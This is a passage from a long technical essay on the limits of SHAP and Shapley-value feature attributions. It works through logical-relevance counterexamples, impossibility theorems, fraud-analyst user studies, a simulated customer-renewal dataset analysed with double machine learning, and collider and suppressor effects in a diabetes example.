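| Third | +1/4 | −1/12 |
| Fourth | 0 | −1/2 |
| SHAP value | +11/64, or +0.172 | −23/192, or −0.120 |

The four SHAP values correctly add up to −3/16, which is the output of 0 minus the base value of 3/16. But ranking the features by absolute SHAP value, as SHAP's charts do by default, puts the irrelevant mute switch ahead of every sensor.

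To find out how common this is, Marques-Silva and Huang explained every input to all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features. In 61.72% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. Auditors look at individual cases, and the problem was less frequent when each input to each function was counted as a case. It occurred in 105,184 of 1,048,544 cases, or about 10%. An irrelevant feature had the single largest value in about 0.16% of cases. These rates don't carry over to real models, because the count gives every possible function equal weight and most of those functions look nothing like what training produces.

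In addition to irrelevant features with large values, a revised version of the *Communications of the ACM* article *Explainability is Not a Game* describes a case in which the only relevant feature gets a value of exactly zero. A college uses a model to predict how many extra-curricular activities each student will take up. The model predicts one for every honours student. Among the other students, it predicts four for arts students from non-urban households, seven for arts students from urban households, and none for everyone else.

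The model predicts one activity for an honours student from an urban household who studies sciences, and it does so because she is an honours student. Yet her SHAP values are 0 for honours, +1/12 for the urban household and −1/2 for sciences. The value for honours is 0 because adding that feature lowers the expected prediction in some orders and raises it in others, and these changes cancel exactly. Adding honours first lowers the expected prediction from 17/12, the average over all twelve possible students, to 1. Adding it last, after "urban" and "sciences", raises it from 1/2 to 1.

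If the predictions for non-honours arts students change from four and seven to two and three, the SHAP value for honours rises to +0.28 and becomes the largest of the three, even though the model treats honours students exactly as it did before. A SHAP value depends on the model's predictions for people quite unlike the person it explains, because the base value and the averages include those predictions.

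### Whose fault the examples are

In the alarm example, SHAP's value of +0.172 for the mute switch is calculated correctly. When an observer learns that the alarm is unmuted, the chance that it will ring doubles from 3/16 to 3/8, and the value reflects that. SHAP compares this case with the average case, while relevance concerns what guarantees the present output. Marques-Silva and Huang anticipate a reply based on the sign of the value, and answer that the mute switch plays no part in setting the output to 0 or in changing it. This is right if one changes as few features as possible. But as soon as a sensor trips, the switch decides whether the alarm rings, which someone trying to understand the alarm would want to know.

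Their notion of relevance is also built for classifiers that output a label, while many of the models in this field output a score. If every feature in a linear model shifts the score at least a little, guaranteeing the exact score requires fixing all of them. Every feature is then relevant, so the notion does not distinguish large influences from tiny ones.

The misleading values come more from the value function than from Shapley's rule. *Explainability is Not a Game* traces them to two properties of the SHAP calculation: it counts every subset of features, and it treats the class labels as numbers to be averaged. In the college example, the second is easy to remove by making the payoff the probability that the model predicts one activity, rather than the average number of activities. Only honours students get that prediction, so honours gets a SHAP value of 1/2 and the other two features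 get zero.

This doesn't help with the alarm, whose output is already 0 or 1, but a different value function does. It gives a group of features 1 if knowing them guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) defines this function to compare its logical explanations with SHAP. Under Shapley's rule, each sensor gets 1/3 and the mute switch gets 0. In general, a feature gets a positive value exactly when it is relevant. An irrelevant feature never adds anything, because if a group is sufficient with it, the group contains an explanation that doesn't include it, so the group was already sufficient without it. A relevant feature adds something in at least one order, because it completes an explanation. Later papers from the same research group also keep Shapley's rule and change the value function.

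The new payoff is hard to compute for a large model because checking a guarantee means ruling out every exception. Huang and Marques-Silva propose their own relevance-respecting score in the 2023 paper and concede that it will be difficult to compute for complex models. They also argue that scores of this kind probably can't be computed in polynomial time, even for a restricted class of Boolean circuits. A sensor's value of 1/3 also shows only that it contributes to the guarantee, not how far it moves the output, which a doctor reading a risk score wants to know.

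In the same paper, the researchers also compared the output of the SHAP package with exactly computed Shapley values and found that the two almost never ranked the features in the same order. If that is right, approximation error adds to whatever is wrong with the definition.

### What the conditions leave out

The usual argument for trusting SHAP is that it satisfies Shapley's four conditions. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) ask whether anybody who wants an explanation would want it to meet those conditions.

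Kumar and colleagues concentrate on the condition about combined games, the one that makes the rule unique. Without it, other rules would qualify, such as one that pays nothing to players who never add anything and splits the prize equally among the rest. Adam and Ben would then get $2.50 each for the quiz instead of $3 and $2. They quote a game theory textbook that describes the condition as "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the others. The condition has a natural meaning when a model is a sum, such as an ensemble of trees, because the SHAP values for the whole model are then the sums of the values for the trees. For other models, it is harder to see why an explanation should obey it.

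SHAP can give two features equal values even when the model's output is much more sensitive to one of them. Take a model that outputs x₁ × x₂, where the two features are independent and average zero. When x₁ is 10 and x₂ is 0.1, the output is 1. Knowing only one feature leaves the expected output at zero, so each feature gets a SHAP value of 1/2. Yet adding 1 to x₂ would raise the output by 10, while adding 1 to x₁ would raise it by only 0.1. Kumar and colleagues prove that SHAP splits the output equally for any product of such features, regardless of their number or sizes.

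The paper then considers what people use explanations for, such as finding out why they got one result and not another. Kumar and colleagues cite social science research finding that people explain things by contrast, by answering "why P rather than Q?" In SHAP, Q is the base value. But if a model gives half of all applicants a risk of 5% and the other half 45%, the base value is 25%, a score that no applicant gets. An applicant with 45% probably wants to know why she didn't get 5%.

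People also tend to explain an outcome by selecting some of its causes. In an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, a beetle grows long wings if it is kept at a certain temperature and has either of two mutations. When a beetle has both mutations, people prefer to cite the temperature, since the wings could not have grown without it but needed only one of the mutations. This preference seems to conflict less with dividing the credit than Kumar and colleagues claim when they call the two fundamentally at odds. Measured from a beetle with none of the three causes, Shapley's rule gives 2/3 of the credit to the temperature and 1/6 to each mutation, so it also ranks the temperature first, though it can't leave the mutations out.

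People also use SHAP values to find out how to get a better result. The values were a poor guide to this for the sickness score, where two symptoms interact, and they can mislead even when a model has only one input. For example, if a model outputs 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of zero and a variance of one, the base value is 0. Someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2 and a SHAP value of +2, yet any change in x would lower the output.

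The third use is to judge whether a model is acceptable, and a small choice by the auditor can affect the judgment. Suppose a lender approves only people who have a steady job and belong to a favoured group. Half of all applicants have a steady job, half belong to the group, and the two are independent. The base value is 1/4, and the output for an approved applicant is 1. With two features in the analysis, the job and the group each get 3/8. The auditor then adds a column for the language of the application form, which in these data always matches the group. Under the conditional version, the job rises to 5/12, and the group and the language get 1/6 each. The lender's rule has not changed, but the group's apparent weight has fallen by more than half. Kumar and colleagues make the general point that two fairness audits of the same function would produce different numbers.

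Under the marginal version, the job and the group would each keep their 3/8, but that version runs the model on impossible applicants, which a lender can exploit. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate against real people but behave differently on the artificial inputs that Kernel SHAP generates. The SHAP values of such a model look fair, so an audit of a lender with something to hide can't rely on them.

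Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are ill-suited as a general measure of importance, but say they might prompt investigations that answer a specific question, such as whether someone made an error in processing a feature. The team with the hypertension model used them this way.

### Two models that share an explanation

Most of these examples are models designed to expose SHAP's weaknesses, so they leave open whether a careful reader could avoid being misled. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that in an important class of situations, no way of interpreting SHAP values is good enough.

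Two models that predict default from income alone show why. Incomes in the reference group are spread evenly from zero to $100,000. Model A predicts a 20% risk of default for everyone except people who earn between $40,000 and $60,000. Within that band, the predicted risk rises in a straight line from 50% at $40,000 to 70% at $60,000. Model B makes the same predictions outside the band, but within it the risk falls in a straight line from 70% to 50%.

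Both models predict a 60% risk for an applicant who earns 50,000, and both have an average output of 28%. Because income is the only feature, its SHAP value is +32 percentage points in both. A raise of 5,000 would increase the predicted risk to 65% in model A but reduce it to 55% in model B. Since the two explanations are identical, nobody can tell from them whether a raise would help the applicant.

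*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* extends this to models with many features. Its theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness is what the 2017 SHAP paper calls local accuracy, and linearity extends Shapley's condition about combined games to weighted sums of models. SHAP meets both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients. Expected Gradients, the method used on the COVID-19 X-rays, averages Integrated Gradients over many reference images. The model must also come from a "moderately rich" class, one flexible enough to change in one region without changing elsewhere, and neural networks easily qualify.

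The setting is a hypothesis test in which an auditor uses the attributions to decide between two statements about how the model behaves near a particular case. For example, the predicted risk may rise with income there, or it may fall. Whatever rule the auditor uses, the success rates for detecting a rise and detecting a fall add up to no more than 100% in the worst case, the same as tossing a coin.

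The theorem limits what attributions guarantee, but they can still be useful on some models. An auditor who knows that a model is linear can work out the direction of a feature's effect from its SHAP value and the person's distance from the average. The problem arises when the auditor doesn't know how the model behaves away from the cases examined, as is usual with a neural network. The theorem is also about local behaviour. In the income example, the two SHAP values still correctly show that both models rate this applicant well above the average.

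In the theorem, "linear" describes how attributions combine when models are combined, and the income models are not very complicated, since each consists of three straight pieces. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) therefore seems to summarize the theorem poorly in saying it is unsurprising because a linear model obviously can't approximate a very complicated one. The paper has its own impossibility result, a proof that attributions can fail on very simple functions when a group of features is correlated. It proposes giving credit to whole groups of features instead.

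Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a simpler alternative called brute-force querying, or running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. They prove that it can outperform both SHAP and Integrated Gradients. For the applicant with an income of 50,000, an auditor needs only to change the income to 55,000 and run the model once more. A Kernel SHAP estimate with 2,000 subsets and 100 reference people would take 200,000 runs and still not answer the question.

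Querying a model works because the auditor starts with a definite question. To test whether an image classifier relies on a watermark, an auditor can remove the watermark from many images and count how many outputs change, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers on X-rays. The auditor has to decide how large a change matters and which other features to hold fixed. If the model's output rises and falls as a feature goes from 50,000 to 55,000, the auditor needs more than one extra run. An outside auditor who receives only a report and a chart can't query the model, which is a good reason to ask for access to it.

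### Analysts and data scientists

An explanation with all these flaws can still help its reader. In their user study of SHAP, Lundberg and Lee asked people how they would divide credit and found that the answers resembled Shapley values. That doesn't show that the values improve anyone's decisions.

Kaur and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at work and surveyed another 197 about interpretability tools, including the SHAP package. The participants used the tools to look for common problems in a dataset and a model. According to Kumar and colleagues, many did not accurately understand what a SHAP analysis represents, yet used it to decide whether the model was ready for deployment. Like the developers who benefit from SHAP when debugging, these participants were professionals who had the data available, but using SHAP doesn't require anyone to check the records.

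Kumar and colleagues also describe fieldwork by Passi and Jackson in a corporate data science team. Managers there declared a model useful because some of the features listed as important matched their intuitions. When other features looked odd, a data scientist reminded the meeting that models don't approach data as humans do. People who reason this way can take a list of features as evidence for a model but never as evidence against it.

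Fraud detection offers a stricter test, because each decision can be checked as right or wrong. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021) asked three professional fraud analysts to review real transactions, half of them fraudulent. The analysts saw the transaction data alone, the data with the model's score, or the data with the score and an explanation from TreeSHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter (a method specific to tree models). They were slowest but most accurate with the data alone. Showing the score made them less accurate, and adding an explanation recovered only part of the loss.

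Whether that counts as a success for explanations depends on the comparison. If the bank is going to show the score anyway, explanations help. A later study, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), tested the same three methods under more realistic conditions, again with three professional analysts. It found no evidence that any of them improved the analysts' performance. With only three people in each study, one analyst's habits can strongly affect the results, so neither study should carry much weight by itself.

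The largest and most recent test, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets on credit, income, maternal health and card fraud. For each case, participants saw a model's risk score and, except in a control condition, a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values, along with short reasons such as that a person's age is high. They decided whether the case was a risk and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. The researchers switched between eight versions of the Shapley value, which differed in how they filled in unknown features, without changing the screen's layout.

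None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy. The estimated odds of a correct decision ranged from 0.76 to 1.19 times those without an explanation, and these differences could be due to chance. For the version with the zero baseline, which fills in zeros for the unknown features, the estimate is 1.04, but the data are compatible with anything from about 0.7 to 1.5. The study could therefore have missed a modest benefit or harm.

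The explanations did raise participants' confidence. The conditional version multiplied the odds of a higher confidence rating by 1.58, a version based on counterfactual cases by 1.55, and one that fills in each unknown feature with its mean by 1.49. If half of the reviews without an explanation had received the top rating, the conditional version would have brought that to about 61%. All eight estimates were increases, but the researchers single out only these three as substantial, so the paper's abstract is a little strong in calling the increase consistent. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice more than it deserves. Many of the participants knew machine learning and Shapley values well, so ignorance probably doesn't explain their higher confidence.

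The two versions that raised confidence most were also the two whose charts most often put the wrong feature first. To produce explanations quickly, the researchers trained neural networks to approximate each version, then checked the approximations against much slower calculations. The approximation named the right top feature at least 80% of the time for most versions, but only 63% of the time for the conditional version and 53% for the counterfactual version. The experiment therefore can't cleanly separate the effect of a definition from the effect of a poor approximation to it.

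Participants found the joint-marginal version clearest. It draws each unknown feature separately, so it produces more impossible combinations of features than any version that preserves how features relate in the data. Explanations that concentrated the credit on a few features, which designers often assume are easier to understand, were associated with lower confidence. Developers can't determine from such technical scores whether an explanation will help analysts, so they have to test it with analysts.

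These studies concern people who decide individual cases, usually in about a minute and without being able to query the model. The evidence that SHAP improves their decisions is weak, but there is better evidence that some versions make them more confident in those decisions. None of the fraud studies tested people using a SHAP chart to choose which records to check next, which is a different task.

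In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared SHAP values for 116 features inside GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with the changes in the model's output when they altered each feature directly. The SHAP values correlated only weakly with the size of these effects (0.26 and 0.28) and did not track their direction. However, the SHAP values explained small classifiers that the researchers had trained to read sentiment from those features, while the effects came from the language model itself, so some of the mismatch may come from differences between the classifiers and the language model.

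## Simulated data in which the true causes are known: customer renewals and diabetes

Nobody knows the true causes of illness or default well enough to check a SHAP chart against them. In a simulation, the researcher writes the causes into the code and can then compare them with the chart feature by feature.

SHAP's own documentation includes a simulated example by Dillon and colleagues, in which a company that sells subscriptions wants to predict which customers will renew. Their code generates 10,000 customers and gives the company eight features of each: the discount offered, the ad spending aimed at the customer, monthly usage, the time since the last upgrade, the number of bugs reported, the number of sales calls, the total number of interactions, and the health of the regional economy. The code also generates two variables that the company never sees: how much the customer needs the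 product and how many bugs the customer ran into.

The probability p that a customer renews follows this formula, with the constants in the code multiplied out:

$$\begin{aligned}\log\frac{p}{1-p} ={}& 1.26\,\text{need} + 0.56\,\text{usage} + 0.70\,\text{economy} + 0.35\,\text{discount} \\ &+ 0.035\,\text{calls} + 0.105\,\text{interactions} - 0.0175\,\text{bugs faced} \\ &+ \frac{0.7}{t/4 + 0.25} + 0\cdot\text{ad spend} - 2.8 + \text{noise}\end{aligned}$$

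Need has a standard deviation of about 1, usage and the economy run from 0 to 1, the discount runs from 0 to 0.5, and t is the time since the last upgrade. Ad spend has a coefficient of zero, and the number of bugs reported does not appear in the formula.

Dillon and colleagues trained an XGBoost model on the eight recorded features and computed its SHAP values. In the bar chart, the three most important features are the discount, ad spend and bugs reported. To find the true effect of a feature, their code sets it to one value for every customer, regenerates everything that depends on it, and records how many customers renew. It then repeats this for other values. This is Pearl's do(X = x) performed literally, which only a simulation allows. These are the results for five of the features, with true effects worked out from the formula:

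| Feature | True effect on the log-odds of renewal | SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | none | more reports raise the prediction |
| Discount | +0.035 for ten percentage points | larger discounts lower the prediction |
| Ad spend | none | more spending raises the prediction |
| Sales calls | about +0.27 per call | calls raise the prediction, but by too little |
| Economy | +0.70 from worst to best | close to the true effect |

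The three features at the top of the chart are all misleading as causes. The chart still describes the model correctly, since the model does predict more renewals for customers who report more bugs. A finance department that only wants to forecast next year's revenue can rely on that pattern as long as customers keep behaving as they do now. The chart becomes unreliable when someone uses it to decide what the company should change.

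### Why four of the features mislead

Customers who need the product use it more, so they run into more bugs, and they report a larger share of the bugs they find. Need is therefore a strong hidden confounder. According to the formula, one standard deviation more need raises the log-odds of renewal by 1.26, while each bug lowers them by only 0.0175, so it would take about 70 bugs to cancel that increase. The average customer runs into about one. Need is not among the model's inputs, so the model uses bug reports as a proxy for it. A company that acted on the chart might make its bug report button more prominent, which would not increase renewals.

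The chart misleads about discounts for the same reason, but in the opposite direction. The sales staff offer larger discounts to customers who seem less interested. In the simulation, about a third of the variation in discounts comes from need, and the rest is random. A discount ten percentage points larger raises the log-odds of renewal by 0.035, but customers who receive it have on average about 0.65 standard deviations less need, which lowers the log-odds by about 0.8. The association in the data is therefore strongly negative even though the true effect is positive, and a manager who read the chart as causal would end discounts that slightly increase renewals.

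Ad spend has no hidden confounder. The code calculates it as monthly usage times a random factor between 0.90 and 0.99, plus 2 if the customer upgraded very recently or 1 if the upgrade was slightly less recent. The whole-number part of ad spend therefore indicates how recently the customer upgraded, and the decimals are nearly a copy of usage. Both recency and usage affect renewal. XGBoost penalises complicated models, so it tends to use one feature that summarises two causes instead of the two causes themselves. Dillon and colleagues point out that this error is harder to spot than the one about bugs, because it seems plausible that advertising increases renewals. The company would discover the mistake only after paying for more advertisements.

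Sales calls increase renewals, but SHAP understates their effect. Each call directly adds 0.035 to the log-odds of renewal. It also counts as an interaction, which adds another 0.105, and slightly raises the customer's need for the product, which adds about 0.126. Interactions therefore mediate part of the calls' effect. The model can hardly distinguish the two because the number of calls equals the number of interactions for about 82% of customers, and SHAP gave most of the credit to interactions. When Dillon and colleagues trained a model on sales calls alone, its SHAP values came much closer to the true effect. This works only because the simulation assigns calls at random. If salespeople mostly called customers who were about to leave, a model trained on sales calls alone would make the calls look harmful.

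### Why the economy comes out right

In the code, the economy is a random number for each customer. Nothing influences it, and it influences only renewal. When the model gives a higher score to customers in a healthy economy, the only possible reason is the economy's effect on renewal, so its effect on the prediction agrees with its effect on renewals.

A feature's SHAP values can be read as its causal effect only if the feature is independent of the other recorded features, which may otherwise share its credit, and of every unrecorded cause of the outcome. The data can help check the first condition. SHAP's bar chart can include a tree diagram that joins features carrying the same information about the outcome. In the renewal data, the diagram joins ad spend to usage and the last upgrade, a warning that they may share credit, and joins the economy to the other features only at the end.

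No chart can show whether the second condition holds. The discount and bugs reported also look fairly independent of the other recorded features, so a reader relying on the diagram might well trust them too. Only someone who knows how the sales staff set discounts would be suspicious. Dillon and colleagues note that features as independent as the economy are rare in practice, except where a company has assigned the feature at random in an experiment.

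### Double machine learning

Since usage and the last upgrade are the only causes of ad spend, and both are in the data, it is possible to separate the effect of ad spend from theirs. Dillon and colleagues do this with double machine learning, a method for estimating the effect of one variable while flexible models deal with the confounders. It has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict ad spend from the other features, and subtract its prediction from each customer's actual ad spend.
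2. Train a model to predict renewal from the same features, again without ad spend, and subtract its prediction from the actual outcome.
3. Fit a line that predicts what is left of renewal from what is left of ad spend. The slope is the estimated effect.

If ad spend causes renewals, customers who get more advertising than their usage and upgrades would suggest should also renew more often than their usage and upgrades would suggest. The algebra is short. Write T for ad spend, X for the other features, and suppose that the outcome is

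$$Y = \theta T + g(X) + \varepsilon$$

where θ is the effect to be found, g is any function of the confounders, however complicated, and ε is noise that averages zero whatever X and T are. Averaging both sides over customers with the same X gives E[Y | X] = θ E[T | X] + g(X). Subtracting this from the first equation removes g altogether:

$$Y - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] = \theta\,\bigl(T - \mathbb{E}[T \mid X]\bigr) + \varepsilon$$

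The two averages are what the models in steps 1 and 2 estimate, and θ is the slope in step 3.

Estimating g, subtracting it from Y, and fitting a line to uncleaned ad spend can bias the estimate of θ. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* that machine learning models deliberately accept some error in return for stability, and any error in g that correlates with ad spend passes into the estimate. When both variables are cleaned, the error in θ depends on products of the models' errors. If both models are off by 0.1, the product is 0.01. The theory therefore typically requires the models' errors to shrink faster than one over the fourth root of the sample size. For 10,000 customers that is 0.1, and its square, 0.01, is on the scale of ordinary sampling error.

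The second safeguard is cross-fitting. The software divides the customers into groups and makes the predictions for each group with models trained on the others, so that no model predicts an outcome it was trained on. Ahrens and colleagues tested a related method on simulated data in which the true effect is zero. Without cross-fitting, estimates from boosted trees averaged 0.37, and none of the 95% confidence intervals in 1,000 runs contained the true value. With cross-fitting, the average was −0.02, and 96% of the intervals contained it.

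In the renewal data, double machine learning correctly found no evidence that ad spend has an effect (p = 0.85), though this is weaker than evidence of no effect. The method uses only the variation in ad spend that the other features don't predict. In this code, that variation comes from the factor between 0.90 and 0.99, so a perfect first model would leave only a few per cent of ad spend for estimating the effect.

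The method failed for the discount. Dillon and colleagues used the same procedure with all seven other features as controls and got a large negative effect. None of those features measures need well, so subtracting what they predict doesn't remove its influence. The part of the discount they don't predict is still larger for customers who need the product less, and the part of renewal they don't predict is lower for those customers. In the algebra, ε now contains need, so it no longer averages zero at every level of discount. To measure the effect of discounts, the company would have to record need or something close to it, or give some customers discounts at random.

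Ahrens and colleagues therefore insist that the method is useful only after a researcher has decided which effect to estimate and which assumptions connect it to the data. Even then, the choice of models for the first two steps matters. When they re-estimated the effect of pay on how quickly workers take up jobs on an online platform, reasonable choices of model led to substantively different conclusions.

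### Controls that do harm

Analysts often can't tell whether another feature is a confounder or a consequence, so they might control for everything. Dillon and colleagues say that controlling is generally safer in doubtful cases, because a needless control tends to hide or split a real effect, while a missing one tends to create a false effect. This is right about mediators such as interactions, but some controls can also create false effects.

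Suppose the company sends a gift to every customer who either saw many advertisements or renewed. Among customers with a gift, those who saw few advertisements must all have renewed. An analyst who controls for the gift would conclude that advertising makes customers less likely to renew, even if it has no effect. The gift is a collider, a variable that two others affect, and comparing people with the same value of a collider creates an association between its causes.

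Hünermund, Louw and Caspi (2021), in *Double Machine Learning and Automated Model Selection*, measured the errors such controls cause. They simulated data with 1,000 observations, 100 candidate controls and a true effect of 1, and used a version of double machine learning that selects its own controls. When ten of the candidates were real confounders, the average error was zero. When those ten were colliders that shared hidden causes with the treatment and the outcome, the average error was −0.12. When they were mediators that shared hidden causes with the outcome, the average error in the estimated direct effect was −0.53, which made the estimate less than half the true effect. With only one bad control among the hundred candidates, the errors were −0.05 for a collider and −0.13 for a mediator. The algorithm selects these variables because, like confounders, they correlate strongly with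 the treatment.

Leaving out variables that come after the treatment doesn't solve the problem, because a collider between hidden causes can come before it. *Estimating Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning* (2024) points out that analysts can't use the data to directly test either the assumption that no important confounder is missing or the assumption that every control is a good one. They have to argue for both from knowledge of the subject.

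### Breakfast and diabetes

A predictive model also conditions on colliders, which helps prediction. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes, despite being told not to. Both diabetes and carbohydrate raise blood glucose, so glucose is a collider. In their simulation, carbohydrate has no effect on diabetes and no association with it. Yet the Shapley values for carbohydrate are negative when the patient has eaten a lot, as if a large breakfast protected against the disease.

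A simplified version makes it possible to follow the calculation by hand. Let D be the severity of a patient's diabetes and C the carbohydrate in the breakfast, both measured from the average. They are independent, with a variance of 1. The glucose reading is

$$G = D + C + \text{noise}$$

where the noise has a variance of 0.25 and all the variables follow bell curves. A model has to predict D from G and C. Subtracting the breakfast from the reading leaves D plus noise, and D accounts for 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, of the variance of that difference. The best prediction is therefore

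$$f(G, C) = 0.8\,(G - C)$$

Take a patient with G = 2 and C = 2. The reading is high, but the breakfast explains all of it, so the prediction is 0, the same as the average. These are the payoffs:

| Features available | Conditional payoff | Marginal payoff |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| glucose only | 0.89 | 1.6 |
| carbohydrate only | 0 | −1.6 |
| both | 0 | 0 |

In the marginal version, glucose adds 1.6 and carbohydrate subtracts 1.6 regardless of which is added first, so their SHAP values are +1.6 and −1.6. The conditional version takes into account that someone with a reading of 2 probably ate more than average. The expected severity given the reading alone is 2/2.25, or 0.89, because D accounts for 1 of the 2.25 units of variance in G. The expected severity given carbohydrate alone is 0, because carbohydrate is independent of D. Averaging over the two orders gives SHAP values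 of +0.44 for glucose and −0.44 for carbohydrate.

Both versions have the right signs for the model. If a clerk entered a larger breakfast and left the glucose reading unchanged, the score would fall. In the data, patients who ate more have milder diabetes on average only when compared with others who have the same glucose reading. The chart doesn't show this condition, and among patients in general there is no association between breakfast size and severity.

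The negative sign is wrong as a claim about causes, because eating more before the test does not change a patient's diabetes. It would not change the score either, since the extra carbohydrate raises G and C by the same amount and the model uses only the difference. The value of −1.6 describes a change in C with G held fixed, which nobody can bring about by eating. The positive value for glucose is also wrong as a causal claim, because in this simulation diabetes raises glucose and not the reverse. A drug that lowered the reading would not change D.

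Martin and Haufe's example has more realistic numbers and a yes-or-no diagnosis. Diabetes affects 15% of patients and adds 40 to the glucose reading, while an average breakfast adds 24. For a patient with a reading of 120, their formula gives a probability of diabetes of about 99% after no breakfast and about 0.5% after an average one. The model is right to use breakfast because it helps with diagnosis, but breakfast's SHAP value is not evidence that eating breakfast prevents diabetes.

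### Features that only remove noise

Carbohydrate is a suppressor in this model, because its only use is to correct the glucose reading for the effect of breakfast. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give another example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, where a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model needs a patient's age to judge whether a reading is unusually high. Age then receives credit, although the disease is no more common among older people.

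Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out how large this credit can become. They used a classification problem in which one feature contains the signal plus noise with standard deviation s₁, and the other contains only noise with standard deviation s₂. The correlation between the two noises is c. In the best linear classifier, the suppressor's weight relative to that of the informative feature is

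$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}$$

With a correlation of 0.8 and three times as much noise in the informative feature as in the suppressor, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large as the informative feature's. Each feature's marginal SHAP value is its weight times its value, so showing only the top features on a chart won't remove the suppressors.

Conditional SHAP also assigns credit to the suppressor, and the amount depends on the other feature as well. In the diabetes example, a patient's conditional SHAP value for carbohydrate is 0.18G − 0.4C. A patient with a reading of G = 2 therefore gets +0.36 for carbohydrate despite having eaten an average breakfast (C = 0).

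It is not clear how often suppressors distort real SHAP charts. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that SHAP and many other methods failed to identify suppressors as unimportant in simulated data, but says the effect on real explanations is hard to estimate and may vary a lot between fields. Wilming and colleagues don't expect real suppressors to be perfectly unrelated to the outcome. Still, many medical measurements have a baseline that depends on age, sex or body size, and a good model has to correct for it.

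Haufe and colleagues go further, arguing that an attribution method should give credit only to features statistically associated with the outcome, and that a method without this property can't reliably serve any of its usual purposes, including finding faults in models. This is persuasive for scientific discovery and for choosing treatments, but it goes too far for debugging. The developers of the hypertension model needed to know whether the score depended on blood pressure drugs, and a nonzero SHAP value was a good reason to look at the records. If the drugs had been suppressors, the check would have taken some time, but it would not have led anybody to a false conclusion about the disease.

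### A correction that needs a causal diagram

The obvious way to avoid suppressors is to examine each feature alone. Carbohydrate has no association with diabetes by itself, so it would get zero. But some features matter only in combination. If an outcome occurs when exactly one of two coins lands heads, neither coin is informative alone, and together they settle the matter. (Martin and Haufe make this argument with the product of two features that are each 0 or 1. Their example doesn't quite work, because a 0 in either feature already settles the product.)

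Martin and Haufe instead keep the combinations and change how the other features enter. In an ordinary Shapley value, a feature's contribution is the change in the expected outcome when it joins a group S of features whose values somebody has observed. In their version, somebody has set those values:

$$\phi^{cc}_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid X_i, \mathrm{do}(X_S)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X_S)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

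The letters cc stand for "causal context". Setting a variable cuts it off from its usual causes, so a glucose reading that somebody has set to 2 carries no information about diabetes or breakfast and can't create an association between them.

In the simplified example, carbohydrate adds nothing when it joins first, because it has no association with D. It also adds nothing when glucose has already been set, so its value is 0. Glucose adds 0.89 when it joins first. When it joins second, setting C is the same as observing it, because nothing in the example affects what the patient eats, so glucose adds 0.8(G − C), which is 0 for this patient. The value of glucose is the average, +0.44. Information about the breakfast still improves the model's predictions, but the improvement now counts towards glucose.

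Martin and Haufe tested the method in four settings. In their breakfast simulation, the corrected values for carbohydrate were zero, as the theory requires. They then generated 3,000 random linear models with eight features each and measured how much adding a second feature as context changed the apparent importance of the first. When the second feature was mainly a collider, observing it usually changed the first feature's importance greatly, while setting its value did not change it. For this test, the method used causal diagrams that an algorithm inferred from the data, which is possible when the relationships are linear and the noise doesn't follow a bell curve.

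The most worrying result comes from a simulation with three features: body mass index (BMI), blood glucose and average blood sugar. BMI is a cause of diabetes in this simulation, and the formula puts the risk at about 12% at a BMI of 25 and about 27% at 35. Yet the ordinary Shapley values for BMI were negative at high BMI, which made it look protective. This happened because BMI also raises both blood measurements. Among patients with the same measurements, a high BMI partly explains the readings and so makes diabetes less likely. The corrected values had the right sign. A doctor would notice the error for BMI, but probably not for an unfamiliar protein.

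The fourth test used real laboratory measurements of eight proteins to predict the level of one from the others. For two of the proteins, ordinary Shapley values differed from the results of analyzing each protein alone, and the corrected values differed less. This is the weakest of the tests because nobody knows the correct importance of each protein. The corrected values should also agree with the one-feature analysis wherever collider bias is the main reason the ordinary values differ from it.

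One drawback of the correction is that the values no longer have to add up to the prediction. For the patient with G = C = 2, they add up to 0.44, while the prediction and the base value are both 0. The method is also slow, because it needs two trained models for each combination of a feature and a context, and the renewal data, with eight features, has 1,024 such combinations. Finally, the formula contains the outcome Y rather than a particular model's output, so ordinary SHAP values are still better for showing what a given lender's or hospital's model does.

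The corrected values do not measure causal effects either. Martin and Haufe deliberately let the feature under study keep its non-causal associations, because otherwise a symptom would never receive credit. Glucose gets +0.44 even though changing it would not affect the diabetes. The do-SHAP variant, which measures only causal contributions, gives zero to both glucose and carbohydrate.

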